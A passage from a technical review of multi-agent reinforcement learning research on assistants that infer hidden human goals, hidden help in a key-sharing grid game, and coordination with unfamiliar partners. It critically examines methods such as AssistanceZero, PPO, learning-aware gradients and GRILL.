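Search matters during training, when it provides better actions for the policy head to imitate, but it made little difference at test time. The version that picks its moves from the policy head alone built 27.3% of the house, compared with 27.0% with search, and saved the human model the same number of actions.

AssistanceZero differs from PPO in several ways besides separating prediction from action, so the comparison doesn't show how much that separation helps. It trained on about 8 million steps instead of 5 million, ran 100 simulations per step, which takes far more computation, and learned repeatedly from stored experience. The failed attempt to add goal prediction to PPO suggests that prediction is not enough by itself, and that the important difference is probably planning, which uses the prediction to estimate the value of each action. A more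 direct test would give a PPO policy the goal head's predictions as input, or combine the goal head with a simple fixed rule for when to build.

### From the human model to real people

An assistant that trains with a frozen partner learns to interpret that particular partner. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight models of human builders. The PPO and AlphaZero models, which only maximise reward, built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other human models. Pure imitation models predicted people's actions well but built too slowly. The most useful models combined imitation with search (piKL). The piKL model they chose completed 44% of a house in five minutes and 91% in twenty, close to the 42% and 95% that human subjects completed.

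With this human model, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the human model's building actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant learned to predict what a human builder would do next, without seeing the plan, and acted on those predictions. It built only 2.3% of the house, or 2.9% after fine-tuning on recordings of an expert human assistant. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that predicting actions directly has a general weakness, because it discards the purpose behind them. A good assistant also often needs to do something different from what the person is about to do.

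Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once under each of four conditions in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced Minecraft player who couldn't see the plan either. Participants rated the helpfulness of the imitator 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

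Laidlaw and colleagues give examples of the assistant's learned behavior. When a person outlined the foundation, it dug out the inside, and when a person started a roof, it continued the roof while the person worked elsewhere. In one case, it had built the walls one block too high. The person removed one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helped remove the rest. The study didn't test PPO with people, so the evidence that PPO fails in this game comes only from simulated partners.

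### Learning the goal apart from acting on it

Several other recent studies train goal inference separately from control, and some of them don't need to know the true goal. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to infer what a person is trying to do. After watching the person's actions so far, the model proposes several goals $m_i$ and gives each a probability $q_i$. Its reward is

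$$\sum_i q_i\big[\log P(\text{actions} \mid m_i) + \log P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i,$$

where $P(m_i)$ is how plausible the goal is in advance. A planner or another language model estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each goal. For any given list of goals, the reward is highest when each $q_i$ is proportional to $P(\text{actions} \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)$, which is the belief an ideal learner would hold. The method therefore replaces the label with a model of how people pursue their goals. A separate planner uses the inferred probabilities to decide how to help.

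In a grid world where a person has to bring two coloured blocks together, this training made the person 23.0% or 24.5% faster, depending on the language model. Before training, the same models gave almost no help. The larger models GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, since superseded, didn't help either, because their guesses kept changing and so the helper kept changing direction. In a household simulation, training raised the speedup from 2.3% to 19.1% for the best of three small models, while another reached only 4.3%. The best model's speedup fell to 10.3% when it proposed a single goal instead of several, and to 5.2% without the last term of the reward, which discourages premature certainty. In a test with 12 people, the trained model made them 19.7% faster, and the untrained one 2.6%.

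These results show that a helper can do well with separately trained goal inference, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare this with training inference and help together. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the question about PPO. Its agent cooks with an unfamiliar partner and sees only the area around itself. The hidden information is the partner's position and next actions rather than a goal. A separate network with its own memory learns to predict them, and the PPO policy receives the predictions as an extra input. PPO's updates can't change this network's memory, so the noisy reward doesn't disturb the predictions.

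In one kitchen layout, the average reward was 181.6 without the predictions and 249.0 with them. Predicting only the partner's position or only its actions gave about 212. When the researchers blocked the predictions in a trained agent, its reward fell most with the partners it could see least. Part of the gain over earlier methods came from a better way of generating training partners. Removing the predictions altogether shows that they are useful, but not that shielding them from PPO makes them useful.

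A separately trained predictor can also learn from the wrong data. Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, first trained a network to infer the hidden state from each agent's history, then trained the agents with a form of independent Q-learning. In three of their four tasks, this gave better final results than learning everything from rewards. In the fourth, HoneyComb, two of ten agents know which two of six fields give higher rewards, and the others must find out by watching where the informed agents go. This method and the two it was compared with all did poorly there, with three seeds each.

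Pritz and Leung blame the training data, which came from randomly moving agents. If the informed agents move at random, their actions are equally likely under every goal, so the predictor correctly learns to ignore them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the evidence in a human's action depends on the human's whole policy. AssistanceZero avoids the problem because its goal head trains on episodes with a human model that is trying to build the house.

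There is also evidence in favour of training goal inference and the policy together. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps a person control a cursor or robot arm. The system keeps a probability for each possible target, and a PPO policy uses these probabilities to decide how strongly to assist. Feedback from the task adjusts both the policy and the goal inference. When the target was highly uncertain, this system finished tasks 23% faster than systems that kept the two separate.

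The result doesn't contradict the Minecraft findings, because Farhadi and colleagues train the goal inference before joint training starts. The inference also starts with a list of possible targets and a formula for how people steer towards them, whereas PPO has to learn to infer the human's goal from scratch. The paper's mathematical argument is about the benefit of using the probabilities of all the targets instead of only the most likely target, which a system with separate training could also do.

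Keeping inference entirely separate from action has another drawback, because an assistant's actions can affect how much it learns about the goal. In an example from *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot helping with cooking can start with work that suits several possible meals and steer the person towards a step that reveals which one they are making. A system that only watches has to wait for that step. AssistanceZero can in principle account for this because its search simulates the human's next actions and updates the predicted plan after each one, so a move that leads the human to reveal more can score higher.

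## The shared key: when a partner's help cannot be seen

Unlike the Minecraft game, where the assistant cannot see what its partner wants, the Manitokan task has the same goal in every episode, but an agent cannot see the help it gets from its partner. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) built this small grid game around a single key that two agents have to share. They named it after the effigies where Indigenous nations of the North American plains left goods for later travellers. At first, none of the nine algorithms they tried learned to share the key reliably, and most learned to stop dropping it.

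### One key and two doors

The grid has 16 cells. At the start of each episode, the game places two agents, two locked doors and one key at random. Each agent needs the key to open its own door, but the two doors look alike. An agent can move forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it, or open a door. It sees only the nine cells around it. Opening its own door earns an agent 0.5. Once both doors are open, each agent earns a further joint reward of 1.0 and the episode ends. Otherwise it ends after 150 steps.

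In a successful episode, Agent 1 finds the key, carries it to its door, opens it and receives a reward of 0.5. The door disappears, but Agent 1 still holds the key, so it drops the key and moves away. Agent 2 finds the key, carries it to the remaining door and opens it. Agent 2 then receives 1.5 and Agent 1 receives another 1.0, so both finish with 1.5. If Agent 1 had kept the key, it would have finished with 0.5 and Agent 2 with nothing.

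A key on the floor looks the same whether the game put it there or Agent 1 dropped it, so an agent cannot identify the drop from a single observation. Malenfant and Richards therefore call the drop a hidden gift. But an agent sees nine cells, more than half of the grid, so one with memory could sometimes notice a key in a cell that was empty before, or see its partner standing next to one. This makes their claim that agents can neither observe nor infer the gift a little too strong.

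Agent 2 doesn't need to know whether Agent 1 has opened the other door, because it should pick up the key and use it either way. The ColorGrid follower, however, has to know the goal colour to choose a block. Hidden help mainly makes learning harder. Suppose Agent 2 is at its door with the key, and Agent 1 has already opened the other door in one episode out of five. Opening the door earns Agent 2 1.5 in that episode and 0.5 in the other four, an average of 0.7. If Agent 2's critic predicts 0.7, the same action in what looks like the same situation has an advantage of +0.8 in one episode and −0.2 in the other four.

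### What it pays to drop the key

An agent that has opened its own door has nothing to gain by keeping the key. If it drops the key, its expected reward is

$$\gamma^{d}\, q \times 1.0,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the partner then finds the key and opens its door in time, $d$ is the number of steps this takes, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.99 in these experiments. With a delay of 30 steps and a partner that succeeds 5% of the time, dropping the key is worth 0.04. With a partner that succeeds 90% of the time, it is worth 0.67. So the reward for the same action arrives late and depends on how much the partner has learned.

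An agent can also drop the key too early, before it has opened its own door. Suppose this mistake lowers its return by 0.15 on average. A network that can't yet tell early drops from late ones, and makes both equally often, learns from the average effect of the two. With a delay of 30 steps, that average is negative until the partner succeeds about 20% of the time. By then, the agent may have almost stopped dropping the key, much as the ColorGrid follower stopped taking blocks before it had learned to recognise the right ones.

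The helping agent must also share in the reward. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) tested this in a kitchen where only one of two chefs can supply ingredients. When both chefs shared credit for intermediate steps, they learned to cooperate. When only the chef who took a step got credit for it, the return fell to 0.4, and in one of the two reward designs the supplier went from putting out 13.8 usable ingredients per episode to 2.1.

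Malenfant and Richards found something similar when they removed the joint reward. The agents earned more of the remaining reward, which went to whichever agent reached the key first, but they never opened both doors. Removing the individual rewards instead made joint success much rarer but did not eliminate it.

### Nine algorithms, all below random play

Each algorithm had ten training runs with different seeds. A run used 32 copies of the game in parallel and played 10,000 episodes in each, so it covered 320,000 episodes. Every policy had a recurrent memory layer. The algorithms were:

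- IPPO and MAPPO.
- A plain policy gradient method, which has a critic but does not use PPO's clipping.
- COMA, which has a central critic that compares each agent's action with the alternatives it could have taken.
- VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN, which combine the agents' individual value estimates into one for the team. MAVEN also explores in a more organised way.
- SAF, which gives agents a learned channel for sharing information and a choice of several policies.

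All nine ended up opening both doors less often than random agents, which succeeded in only a few percent of episodes. A batch of 32 random episodes would therefore contain about one success. Single PPO and plain policy gradient agents learned to fetch a key and open a door, so the difficulty does not come from the game without a partner.

The algorithms failed in different ways. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN stopped dropping the key entirely and also earned little from their own doors. Malenfant and Richards suspect the shared value estimates were too noisy, because most episodes gave one of the agents no reward. MAPPO and SAF agents learned to open their own doors and then kept the key. IPPO agents kept dropping the key, but one agent's drops increased while the other's decreased, and then the pattern reversed. This gave IPPO a slightly higher rate of joint success than most of the other algorithms.

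Malenfant and Richards then gave the agents more information, in two steps:

| Extra input | Algorithms in the published curves | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| None | All nine | All below random play |
| Whether the agent's door is open and whether it holds the key | COMA, MAPPO, QMIX, plain policy gradient | All below random play |
| The agent's own last action | COMA, MAPPO, QMIX, plain policy gradient | Plain policy gradient far above random play, the others as before |

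The door and key signals show an agent directly whether it is time to drop the key. The agent still has to learn what they mean before dropping becomes too rare to learn from. ColorGrid agents also failed when they could see the goal colour but faced the full penalty from the start.

### Why an agent's own last action might matter

*Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) explains that agents with limited views may in principle need their whole history, including their own actions. If an agent always does the same thing after the same observations, the observations alone determine its past actions, so listing the actions adds nothing. *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2017) accepts this argument but points out that recurrent networks train on shortened histories, from which the missing actions can't be worked out. Policy gradient agents also choose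 their actions partly at random, so even a complete record of their observations would not always determine what they did.

How much the extra input helps depends on the task. In *Agent-State Construction with Auxiliary Inputs* (2022), past actions were vital to a recurrent agent in a navigation task where it could observe very little. Past actions made at most a marginal difference in a second task, where the agent had to judge rocks from a distance.

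In the Manitokan task, an agent that has just dropped the key is close to it and empty-handed, just as it was before picking it up, but now it has to leave the key alone. If its last action was a drop, it has good reason to walk away. Malenfant and Richards reason similarly that the agents needed to know they had dropped the key to connect the drop with the joint reward.

The information in the last action can't fully explain why it helped. When an agent drops the key, the signal for holding it switches off, so an agent with memory could already have detected the drop in the failed runs. The last action may be easier for a network to use than the change in that signal, or it may also help with moving around. It is unclear whether the successful agents still received the door and key signals.

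Further tests showed that the success was fragile. One past action was enough, but two or four made the results worse, and eight or sixteen brought them back to about the level reached with one. This odd pattern may be partly noise. Shuffling the order of eight past actions reduced joint success almost to zero, so the agents were using the sequence and not just the mix of actions.

Agent 1 normally moved first in every step. Joint success fell greatly when the order alternated between episodes, and nearly disappeared when the order was chosen at random. Malenfant and Richards suggest that the agents became uncertain about who would reach the key first when both were equally close. The successful agents may therefore have relied partly on a convention about who goes first, like the agents in the Prediction Game that learned to act in a regular pattern.

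An extra reward of 1 for the first time an agent dropped the key after opening its door made joint success rise faster, although the agents still struggled. A penalty for every step that an agent held the key after opening its door was meant to encourage help, but it made agents avoid the key altogether, which is another collapse to inaction. The paper gives the penalty as 0.5 in one place and 1 in another, but even at 0.5, a single step of holding the key cancels the reward for opening the door.

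### A correction for a partner that is still learning

Results for plain policy gradient agents varied widely even with the last action as an input. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the joint reward, whose value to one agent depends on a partner that changes with every update.

A simplified version shows where the partner's policy enters the gradient. Suppose Agent 1 goes first. Let $a(\theta_1)$ be the probability that it opens its door and leaves the key, and $b(\theta_2)$ the probability that Agent 2 then opens the other door. Leaving out discounting, the expected joint reward is

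$$J_c = r^c\, a(\theta_1)\, b(\theta_2),$$

and Agent 1's gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J_c = r^c\, b(\theta_2)\, \nabla_{\theta_1} a(\theta_1).$$

Here $r^c$ is the joint reward of 1.0. Agent 2's policy scales everything Agent 1 learns about leaving the key. If $b$ rises from 5% to 90%, the push towards leaving the key becomes 18 times as strong, though the action itself has not changed.

The ordinary gradient treats $b$ as fixed. Methods known as learning-aware take into account that the partner will update too. Malenfant and Richards split an agent's return into its individual reward and the joint reward, and add a term for the joint part:

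$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(a^1 \mid o^1)\,Q(o^1,a^1) + \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}J_c\;\Psi\big], \qquad \Psi = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_2(a^2 \mid o^2)]}.$$

$Q$ is the expected return after an action. The second derivative measures how the effect of Agent 1's parameters on the joint reward changes as Agent 2's parameters change. $\Psi$ has a magnitude of 1.4 if Agent 2 chooses between two final actions with equal probability, and about 18 if it chooses one of them 99% of the time. The correction therefore has more weight when Agent 2's final action is more predictable.

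The derivation assumes that the episode succeeded, that the partner's policy is differentiable, and that the two policies are statistically independent. It also requires knowing in advance which part of the reward is joint. An earlier form of the theorem, in Malenfant and Richards's preprint, assumes that the agent using the term is the first to open its door.

The mathematics is better read as motivation for the extra term than as proof that the ordinary gradient is wrong. The derivation differentiates the joint reward, but that reward is a fixed number, and the agents' parameters affect only the chance of getting it. For a fixed partner, the ordinary gradient of the joint reward is already correct, as Peshkin and colleagues' result on shared rewards implies. The extra term also has the wrong sign as written, because Malenfant and Richards treat the average log-probability as the entropy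 when it is minus the entropy. Finally, a second derivative across two sets of parameters is a matrix, which can't be added directly to a gradient. LOLA, an earlier learning-aware method, solves this by multiplying the matrix by the gradient of the learning agent's own return with respect to the partner's parameters.

A simpler version, called self-correction, replaces the partner's policy and parameters with the agent's own, on the grounds that both agents have the same optimal policy. The agent then doesn't need access to its partner's, but the substitution is only reasonable when the two roles are alike. The roles of an informed partner and an uninformed learner would not be.

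Malenfant and Richards compared these versions over 26,000 episodes per copy of the game, with the last action as an input. Plain agents, agents with an entropy bonus and agents with either correction all reached fairly high joint success, and differed mainly in its variance. The plain agents had high variance with steep spikes, and the entropy bonus changed little except very early in training. The full correction made the variance somewhat lower and steadier, and self-correction made it lowest. The plot's scale suggests variances of up to about 0.06, or a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points in the success rate. Two versions of LOLA reached a similar median success rate but were less stable than self-correction.

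Reversing the sign of the self-correction term during training made agents compete for the key and reduced joint success, so the term affects behaviour as well as variance. This also suggests that the code uses the intended sign, regardless of the sign in the formula. The term's value had a correlation of 0.996 with the success rate, but this is weak evidence that the term causes success, because the term is zero when there is no joint reward and would rise with success in any case.

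### Was it really PPO that failed?

Malenfant and Richards conclude from the runs with action history that the ordinary policy gradient can handle this credit assignment problem but PPO cannot, because it limits policy change. If so, clipping would be a handicap here, although IPPO needed it for its good results in StarCraft. A plausible mechanism is that when dropping the key is rewarded in only a few batches, clipping discourages PPO from raising the probability of dropping it by more than a fifth per batch. Starting from a 1% chance of dropping the key at some point, it would take about 13 such increases to reach 10%.

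But the experiment did not isolate clipping. The published settings for the two methods differ in several ways:

| Setting | Plain policy gradient | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Joint | Separate for each agent |
| First layer | Fully connected, 27 inputs | Convolutional |
| Optimiser | RMSprop | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Clipping range | None | 0.2 |
| Passes over each batch | Not listed | 15 |

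"Joint" appears to mean that both agents share one set of weights. If so, the plain agents pooled their experience and the IPPO agents did not, which could matter a great deal when useful episodes are rare. The agents' names don't make this clearer. Malenfant and Richards call the successful agents PG models in the preprint's appendix and decentralised PG algorithms in the journal version, but both versions list a joint policy network. The IPPO settings were also not obviously good, since 15 passes over each batch led to worse MAPPO policies than five or ten in Yu and colleagues' StarCraft experiments.

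It is unclear whether the IPPO agents had a critic. The journal version describes IPPO as having no value function, but its list of settings includes a value network and a loss for training it. Standard IPPO has a critic. Without one, PPO would have to use the return in place of the advantage, so an episode with zero return would barely change the policy, as in Ndousse and colleagues' locked-door example. PPO with and without a critic are different learning algorithms, and the rest of the paper doesn't show which one produced the IPPO results.

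IPPO is also missing from the published curves for agents with extra inputs. Malenfant and Richards say in their discussion that PPO-based agents, including IPPO, still failed with action history, but they show this only for MAPPO. There is therefore good evidence that their version of IPPO failed on the basic task, but only weak evidence that standard IPPO would fail when given its last action. A direct test would add clipping and repeated passes over each batch to the successful policy gradient agents and change nothing else. Malenfant and Richards say the cause of PPO's failure is not fully resolved.

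A related experiment adds some evidence about MAPPO. In *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025) trained four agents on a 30 by 30 grid with a different kind of berry in each quarter. At the end of an episode, each agent received a reward that grew exponentially with the number of kinds it had collected. Over 7,000 episodes and ten seeds, the rate at which agents dropped berries fell almost to zero, which resembles what MAPPO agents did with the key. But the agents mostly stayed in their own quarter and could apparently have fetched the other berries themselves, so the failure may have more to do with exploration than with hidden help.

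## Reaching and foraging: not knowing whether goals overlap

In the Manitokan task, the two agents always benefit from cooperating, because both gain when both doors are open. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) studied a learner that must also decide whether cooperation is worthwhile, since its partner may have different goals. Research on ad hoc teamwork, or working with unfamiliar partners, usually gives every agent the same reward. In their study each agent has its own, so the games are not strictly cooperative.

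### Two games in which cooperation is optional

Cooperative reaching takes place on a small grid with a tile in each corner and one in the centre. A corner gives a reward only if both agents occupy it, and each agent then gets 1 or 0 depending on its own goals. An agent that reaches the centre tile alone gets 0.2. An agent that steps on any of these tiles has to stay there, so it can't correct a bad choice.

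In level-based foraging, the agents collect apples, oranges and plums. Each fruit has a level, and the combined level of the agents collecting it must be at least that high. Both agents are at level 1, so one agent can collect a level-1 fruit, but a level-2 fruit takes both. An agent's goals determine which fruits earn it a reward, and fruits that need two agents always give a larger reward.

A goal is worth pursuing if it pays the learner and the learner can achieve it, either alone or because the partner has the same goal:

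$$G^* = G^{\text{learner}} \cap \big(G^{\text{partner}} \cup G^{\text{solo}}\big).$$

Suppose the learner gets a reward at the two top corners and the centre. If the partner also gets a reward at both top corners, the learner should head for one of them (full overlap). If the partner gets a reward only at the top left corner, the learner should go there (partial overlap). If the partner gets a reward only at the bottom corners, the learner should settle for the centre (no overlap).

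The learner sees the whole grid and a noisy cue to its partner's goals. For each goal, the cue is 1 if the partner has that goal and 0 if not, plus random noise with a variance of 0.05. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 would be wrong only about 1% of the time, so the partner's goals are barely hidden in the main experiment. The partners follow fixed scripts, which rules out non-stationarity as a cause of failure.

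### Three errors

Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained plain PPO for 10 million steps in reaching and 50 million in foraging, with 20 seeds per game. They tested each agent for 1,000 episodes in each of the three scenarios. They did the same with LIAM and OMG, two methods that add a separate network to PPO. LIAM's network learns to predict the partner's actions, and OMG's learns to infer what the partner is trying to reach next.

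They looked for three errors: pursuing a goal that would give the agent no reward, cooperating when the partner has no reason to join in, and passing up worthwhile cooperation.

In reaching, every method avoided corners that were worthless to it. When goals overlapped partly or fully, all the methods earned about as much as a scripted agent that knew everyone's goals, although they cooperated less than was optimal. When goals did not overlap, they all headed for corners where the partner would never join them. PPO did worst, choosing the right tile less than 30% of the time.

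The rewards help to explain this. A corner is worth five times as much as the centre, so heading for a corner has the higher expected reward whenever the partner is more than 20% likely to go there. Suppose a third of training episodes have no overlap, and a learner that ignores the cue meets its partner in half of the others. It would earn 0.33 per episode from corners, compared with 0.2 from always choosing the centre. Learning to recognise the no-overlap episodes and choose the centre in them would add only 0.07. Similarly, ColorGrid's follower learned to take every block when the reward for a right block was four times the penalty for a wrong one.

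In foraging, PPO made all three errors, and so did LIAM and OMG:

| Error | Scenarios where it can happen | PPO, LIAM and OMG | GRILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a worthless goal | All three | In all three | Never |
| Futile cooperation | Partial and no overlap | In both | Almost never |
| Missed cooperation | Partial and full overlap | In both | In both, slightly more than the others |

As in ColorGrid, a visible goal was therefore not enough for PPO. The foraging agents did not collapse to inaction, though, because a failed attempt apparently only loses them time. The measure may exaggerate the first error, since it counts every use of the "collect" action next to a fruit as an attempt, including careless ones.

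### GRILL: imitation for movement, PPO for goals

Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method, GRILL, uses imitation to learn how to walk to an apple and pick it up, which is the same for every agent. It uses PPO only to learn whether to go for the apple, which depends on both agents' goals.

The imitation stage uses 2 million steps of recorded play by scripted agents, cut into stretches in which an agent pursues a single goal. An encoder network reads a whole stretch and gives it a label $\hat g$ from a fixed set. One decoder network uses the label to predict each action, and another uses it to predict the final observation from the first. Training minimises

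$$-\lambda \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid o_t, \hat g) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\,\big\| o_{\text{end}} - \hat o_{\text{end}}(o_0, \hat g) \big\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two predictions. Nobody tells the network what the goals are. But a label is useful only if it carries information about where the agent is going, so the labels should come to stand for goals. GRILL then keeps only the action decoder, which turns a label and an observation into a move.

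In the second stage, PPO learns which label to choose in each situation. This makes early exploration much more productive, because a randomly chosen label sends the agent to some fruit, while random moves rarely reach any.

GRILL earned far more than the other methods in foraging, and it pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time in every scenario. However, an agent could score 100% on the second measure without cooperating, by collecting only rewarding level-1 fruit, which is always worthwhile because the agent can collect it alone. GRILL cooperated too little when goals overlapped partially or fully, so it may have moved some way towards this safe strategy.

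A better test is how much more often an agent pursues two-agent goals when the agents' goals fully overlap than when they don't overlap at all. An agent that always cooperates or never cooperates has a difference of zero. GRILL had a larger difference than the other methods in both games, so it adapted to its partner. In the reaching game, it still went for corners too often when there was no overlap.

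Taylor-Davies and colleagues shortened GRILL's PPO training by 2 million steps to compensate for its use of recordings. The comparison still favours GRILL, because the recordings show competent agents, while the PPO baseline learns from scratch. Giving the baseline the same recordings to imitate before training would show how much of the gain comes from GRILL's two-level design.

### Making the partner's goal harder to see

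GRILL-M adds a network with memory that learns to predict the partner's next action, and passes what this network has learned to the part that chooses goals. In reaching, this made no noticeable difference. The partner's route already gives its goal away there, and the cue is clear. In foraging, Taylor-Davies and colleagues made the cue noisier and then removed it:

| Cue to the partner's goals | Chance of misreading one entry by rounding | GRILL-M's gain in average return over GRILL |
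|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 0.05 | 1% | 5.5% |
| Noise variance 1.0 | 31% | 95.2% |
| No cue | – | 142.6% |

The gain grew steadily at the noise levels in between. A worse cue can't make GRILL-M's task easier, so the gain presumably grew because plain GRILL's performance fell more.

Memory may explain much of the gain. The published network descriptions list recurrent layers only in the partner-modelling parts of LIAM, OMG and GRILL-M, so plain PPO and plain GRILL apparently had no memory. Without a cue, an agent with no memory sees where its partner is but not where the partner came from. Memory would also help with a noisy cue if the game draws new noise at every step. In that case, averaging ten readings at a variance of 1.0 would cut the misreading rate from 31% to about 6%. Adding a recurrent layer to GRILL without the prediction task would separate the effect of memory from that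 of prediction.

Lack of memory is a less convincing explanation for PPO's errors with the clear cue, because LIAM and OMG had memory and made the same errors.

Another way of showing a partner's intentions has also helped. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a game where two players have seven steps to point at cards and must then pick the same card out of five. Independent PPO agents always succeeded with the partner they had trained with, but did no better than chance with a partner from another training run.

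Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, gives each agent a map of where its partner's network is attending. It also trains agents to focus on the objects that the partner will attend to next, and shuffles colours and positions so that a rule like "always pick green" can't work. MATE agents succeeded 82% of the time with strangers. Without the partner's attention map, they did no better than chance, and neither did agents trained with shuffling alone. In a version of foraging where every apple takes two agents, MATE's score barely fell with strangers, from 0.460 to 0.446, while independent PPO's fell from 0.356 to 0.229.

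### Signals that only a training partner understands

These gaps between familiar and unfamiliar partners matter for hidden goals, because a pair that trains together can invent a private code. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, built kitchens where only one cook can see the recipe. They trained PPO agents with recurrent memory in pairs, with ten seeds, and then mixed the pairs:

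| Kitchen | Same partner as in training | Strangers | Strangers, after training from varied starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button reveals the recipe, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 |
| A button reveals the recipe, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 |
| Feedback after each delivery, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| Feedback after each delivery, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 |
| Only the partner's cooking reveals the recipe, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 |

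The high scores in the first column show that PPO can train a pair to handle a hidden goal, even though wrong deliveries lose points. But the pairs often did so through arbitrary signals, such as an ingredient left on the middle counter. A stranger who doesn't know these signals delivers the wrong dish repeatedly or stops working. An ingredient on a counter stays visible, which may be partly why memory didn't help in Tessera and colleagues' experiments with this version of Overcooked.

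Unfamiliar partners also cause trouble unrelated to codes, because they create situations that the agent has never met. Starting training episodes from more varied states reduces this problem. In the original Overcooked, where nothing is hidden, this cut the average drop in score with unfamiliar partners from 61 points to 8 in one kitchen and from 104 to 44 in another. It also helped a lot in the last kitchen in the table, but did little in the others, where agents had to agree on what a signal meant.

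Benintendi and colleagues' independent PPO agents did better in that last kitchen, scoring 167.6 with familiar partners and 104.2 with strangers. Each agent's view of the kitchen was centred on itself, which probably made it harder to build codes around fixed positions. MATE scored higher than these agents with strangers (132.2) but lower with its own partner (143.3).

### Training partners that make PPO model its partner

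Varied partners make a private code less useful and give an agent a reason to work out who its partner is. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* tested this in five Overcooked kitchens, with partners of varying speed. The learner could choose whether its partner prepared ingredients or served soup. Recurrent PPO agents trained with varied partners did better with new partners than agents trained with a single partner or without memory.

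A simple classifier could also predict the partner's speed from the agents' memory, and its accuracy rose during the episode. When the learner couldn't choose its partner's job, the memory contained much less information about speed, even less than in agents that had only met one partner. So varied partners were not enough, and the learner also needed a decision that depended on the partner's abilities.

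In another test, the agents could see only their own position, direction and held object. Those trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. So memory was crucial when agents couldn't see their partner. But the hidden trait was the partner's competence, and every partner was trying to make soup.

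Zhang, Liang and colleagues went further in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) by varying both the partners and the kitchens. Their recurrent PPO agent trained with six frozen partners, each saved at early, middle and late stages of its own training, and learned to adjust to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but in the pot that would complete a soup if its partner was a beginner. With 73 human players, it scored higher than all the methods it was compared with.

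The memory of the agent trained with diverse partners contained information about how well trained its partner was, while the memory of an agent trained only with copies of itself did not. But the first agent was also trained to predict the next state, like the learners in Goal Cycle, so partner diversity may not explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues also found that the memory captured the partner's broad skill rather than its upcoming actions. A hidden goal requires something closer to predicting those actions.

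A separate partner-modelling network helps in some games and hurts in others. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared PPO with two such methods, LIAM and MeLIBA, after searching up to 140 settings for each method in each game. MeLIBA did much better than PPO in Overcooked. Neither method helped much in foraging, and both did much worse than PPO in a small version of Hanabi. *JaxAHT* suggests that this is because Overcooked partners take on distinct roles, so the best response depends heavily on who the partner is, while recurrent PPO can learn what it needs in the other games without a separate network. Everyone had the same goals in that version of foraging, whereas GRILL-M's large gains came when the partner's goals varied and the cue was poor.

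Experience with many partners doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to adapt to new ones. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, trained sequence models on recordings of PPO agents learning to cook with 80 different partners. The models then cooked with scripted partners they had never met. The models' scores stayed flat from one episode to the next and averaged about the same as random play. Longer histories, a recurrent network and information about the partner's actions made little difference. Because these models learned from recordings, the result doesn't show that PPO agents would fail if they trained directly with the same partners. The scripted partners also behaved very differently from the ones in the recordings.

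Training with diverse partners can even determine whether agents cooperate at all. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learners used A2C, an actor-critic method without PPO's clipping, and a network with memory. They played half their games against each other and half against opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other, and the results were consistent over ten seeds.

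Without the fixed opponents, or when told whom they were facing, the learners ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues argue that the mixed games teach an agent to adapt to its opponent within a game, which lets the opponent steer it towards cooperation. When two such agents try to steer each other, both become more cooperative. An agent that already knows its opponent's identity doesn't need to learn to adapt this way. The players had conflicting interests, so the mechanism may not carry over to a helper that must infer a hidden goal, but the result suggests that giving a learner information can remove its reason to learn to infer it.
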